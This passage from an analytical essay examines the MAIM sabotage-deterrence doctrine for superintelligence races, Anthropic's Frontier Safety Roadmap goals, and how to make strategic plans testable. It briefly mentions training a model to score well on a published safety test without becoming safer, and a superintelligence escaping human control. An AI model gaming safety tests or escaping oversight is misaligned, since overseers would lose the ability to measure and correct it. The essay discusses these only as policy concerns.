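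The critics also doubt that sabotage would do enough damage. Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. If someone corrupts a training run, the developers can go back to an earlier saved copy. MIRI reports that in war games about AI, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other and both continued, but more slowly. These games depended on the players' assumptions, as the SIGMA games did, and MIRI admits that the sample is small.

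Hendrycks and Khoja reply that today's projects are unusually easy targets. Their data centres are too large and give off too much heat to bury easily, security at most developers is lax, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile. That may be true now, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is sympathetic to MAIM, warns that if projects became resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the situation would become dangerously unstable.

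A formal model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why so much depends on sabotage. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π

Here π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate, D is the damage if it does retaliate, and I is a loss the attacker suffers whether or not the enemy retaliates. If I is 1, D is 100 and π is 10 per cent, attacking makes sense only if the prize is worth more than 910. If D doubles, that figure rises to 1,810, so the standoff is safer when war would be more destructive. In the model's AI race, a state that holds back gets almost nothing if its rival succeeds and suffers the full disaster if its rival loses control. A worse disaster therefore gives it little reason to hold back. The threat of sabotage could deter it, but only if the sabotage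 would work.

Governments may also be unwilling to carry out the threat. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might then prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change once governments understand the stakes, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. To be testable, their prediction needs a date by which attitudes should have changed.

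### The rival explanation

In the later *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND critics, expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", at different times in different fields. In that case no state would face a sudden choice between sabotage and subjugation. He observed in early 2026 that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to be thinking in MAIM's terms. Later that year China's minister of state security published an essay on six dangers of AI, including one to the country's political regime. Beijing still rejected American calls to slow down (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*).

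If no bid for dominance comes, supporters of MAIM and of Mazarr's theory could both claim they were right. But the two theories lead to opposite advice. Mazarr wants each country to promise not to attack the other's AI projects, and to hide, disperse and harden its own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the AI industry more resilient. Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend MAIM, think rivals could see hardening as a drastic escalation.

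Watching what happens when one country starts to protect its data centres is therefore a better test than waiting for a bid. Supporters of MAIM should expect threats and rising tension, while supporters of resilience should expect both sides to become calmer. A government could protect a few sites first and see how its rival reacts before doing more. The result would still need careful interpretation, because a country might harden its sites in response to tension that was already rising.

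### Anthropic's public goals

Anthropic introduced the *Frontier Safety Roadmap* with version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in a real attempt to set goals in public and report on them. It calls the goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and hopes they will put useful pressure on its staff, as the old requirements did. It gave five examples of these goals.

| Goal | What meeting it would show |
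|---|---|
| Launch "moonshot" research projects on information security | The projects have begun |
| Develop a way of attacking Anthropic's own systems that outdoes the hundreds of people in its bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws | The new method beats an existing one |
| Introduce systematic measures to make Claude follow its constitution, the document describing how it should behave | The measures are in place |
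| Keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats and misconduct | The records exist and the search is running |
| Publish proposals for government rules that grow stricter as risks increase | The proposals are public |

On 2 April 2026, about five weeks later, Anthropic announced that it had achieved two goals by launching the moonshot projects and finishing an internal report on how different rules for keeping data could improve its safeguards. It replaced the first goal with more detailed ones for the projects.

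Both achievements are completed tasks, so Anthropic would still have met both goals if someone stole Claude next year. Completing the tasks is evidence that Anthropic carried out its plan, which would make a later failure more informative. But it does not test whether the projects make theft harder or whether better records catch misconduct.

Of the five examples, only the one about attacking Anthropic's own systems compares performance with a benchmark, and the company would still have to decide whether to count flaws or weigh them by severity. The goal about records could also become a test. Anthropic could predict that its system would flag at least 16 of 20 harmless violations, which a few employees would then secretly stage over three months. If the system flagged five, the company would learn that the records existed but the monitoring did not work.

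Anthropic also has a theory that publishing the roadmap's goals makes staff move faster. Two goals met within weeks are weak evidence for it, because staff may have been about to finish that work anyway. A better test would be a difficult goal that several departments had neglected before Anthropic published it.

Anthropic grades its own progress on the roadmap. In April it strengthened outside checks on its Risk Reports, which are separate from the roadmap. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, can now request external reviews of those reports and approve the reviewers. The roadmap grades would be more credible if the same reviewers gave them.

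### Targets, secrets and unclear results

As with Rumelt's kernel, a plan can fill in every part of the form and still rest on a false diagnosis. One problem the form itself creates is that people who know the measure will try to improve the measured result instead of the outcome it stands for. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reported in 2006 that after English emergency departments got a four-hour target for treating patients, some patients waited in ambulances outside, where the clock had not started. AI developers can likewise train a model to do well on a published safety test without making it safer in general. The usual defence is for the judge to keep some tests secret and change them often.

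Opponents read published plans as well. If the United States announced exactly which Chinese project it would sabotage, China could stop just short of that. If it also announced that it would abandon the policy after two years without results, China would know how long to hold out. So Hendrycks and Khoja have a good reason to want some ambiguity. A government can reduce this conflict between secrecy and testability by giving the full form to a few legislators or judges in confidence. It could also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text, to prove later that nobody had changed a word. But outsiders still couldn't criticise the plan before it went wrong.

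Thresholds can be unclear even to the people who write them, as Anthropic found with its tests for dangerous abilities. Its threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one was also unclear. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI was improving twice as fast or that researchers had become twice as productive. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant the first. Under the second reading, Anthropic might have been close to the threshold, because its staff reported that AI had roughly doubled their coding productivity.

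Planners can't remove every ambiguity, but they can decide in advance how to treat an unclear result. They could count it as a pass for a model that only employees use and as a failure for one about to be released to the public. They can also record every change of wording. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of most revisions to its policy, so readers can check whether a threshold was changed before or after a model approached it.

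Nobody could use the seventh entry to end a plan after a superintelligence had escaped human control, so the result that ends the plan has to come from an earlier link in the chain. For MAIM, an American intelligence agency could try to find a large AI project that another part of the government had deliberately hidden, and record how many weeks it took. If the agency needed nine months and a recursion could succeed in six months, the plan would have failed without an attack.

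Passing such tests is less informative than failing them. Suppose a plan has four links, and tests show that each of the first three is 95 per cent likely to hold. If planners give the untested last link an even chance, the whole plan has a 43 per cent chance of working (0.95³ × 0.5). Certainty about the first three would raise that only to 50 per cent. To justify a higher estimate, planners need evidence about the last link from weaker systems that can fail safely, and OpenAI and MIRI disagree about how far such evidence applies to stronger ones.
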